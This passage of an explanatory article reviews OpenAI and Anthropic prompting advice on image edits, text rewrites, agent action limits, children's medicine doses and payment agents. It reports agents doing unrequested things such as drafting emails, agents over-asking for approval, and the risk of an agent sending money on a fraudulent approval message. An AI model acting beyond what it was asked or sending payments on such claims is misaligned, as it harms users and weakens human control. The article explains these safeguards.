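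Several of these prompts also include instructions meant to prevent exaggeration. In one, for a picture of a person running from a bear, the image should look like a real photograph and not "an overly enhanced or cinematic movie-poster image". Another, for a portrait of an elderly sailor, rules out glamorization and heavy retouching. OpenAI doesn't show what the model produces without these instructions, but it presumably included them because they are sometimes necessary.

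OpenAI doesn't always follow its own advice. After making a billboard scene, it asks only, "Make it look like a winter evening with snowfall," with no reminder to preserve the headline. That may be fine for a demonstration, where someone can check the sign and try again, but small unwanted changes can accumulate over further edits.

Image editors probably need more of these reminders than coding agents do. A coding agent can change three lines of a file and leave the rest exactly as it was, but an image model often produces the whole picture again, so a request to change a person's coat may also change their nose.

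Models also need instructions about what to keep when they rewrite a whole text. OpenAI suggests telling the model to preserve the document's length, structure and type first, and only then to improve the style. Its sample instruction forbids new claims, extra sections and a more promotional tone. These limits may suit someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter of complaint, since a longer, more polished letter isn't necessarily more convincing.

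For agents, the equivalent is a limit on actions. Anthropic warns that Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email or backing up code. The company advises telling Claude to report what it finds and wait before fixing anything when a user is only describing a problem or thinking aloud.

Under OpenAI's sample policy for GPT-5.6, an agent asked for an explanation or a review should look but change nothing. If the user asks for a repair, the agent can edit the relevant files and run harmless tests without asking permission. It must get confirmation before buying or destroying anything, changing an outside system, or taking on much more work than the user requested.

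OpenAI advises stating each of these limits only once. Repeating "ask first" can make the agent request approval for safe actions that the user obviously expected. GPT-6 Astra also tends to ask more questions by default, so a developer who used an old prompt with the new model could get both problems.

For applications that might discuss children's medicines, Anthropic gives developers instructions to copy word for word, which vary by model. Some explain that a small dosing error can seriously harm a young child. Others leave out that explanation and simply forbid any dose that doesn't come from a product label in the conversation, including one Claude remembers. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it evidently doesn't expect a reason to be enough for every model.

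Its instructions for agents that handle money run to more than 250 words. Claude must not send a payment, even if someone says they have checked and approved it. It should prepare the payment and leave a person to release it.

A reason would be a poor substitute for an explicit ban here. If the prompt said only that mistaken payments are hard to recover, Claude might reasonably accept a message saying that the manager had checked the figures. That message could be mistaken or fraudulent, and the ban rules out that exception in advance. Developers whose agents are meant to send payments can remove the ban. Either way, Anthropic says a person should approve every use of a tool that can move money, because the instructions can't enforce anything by themselves.
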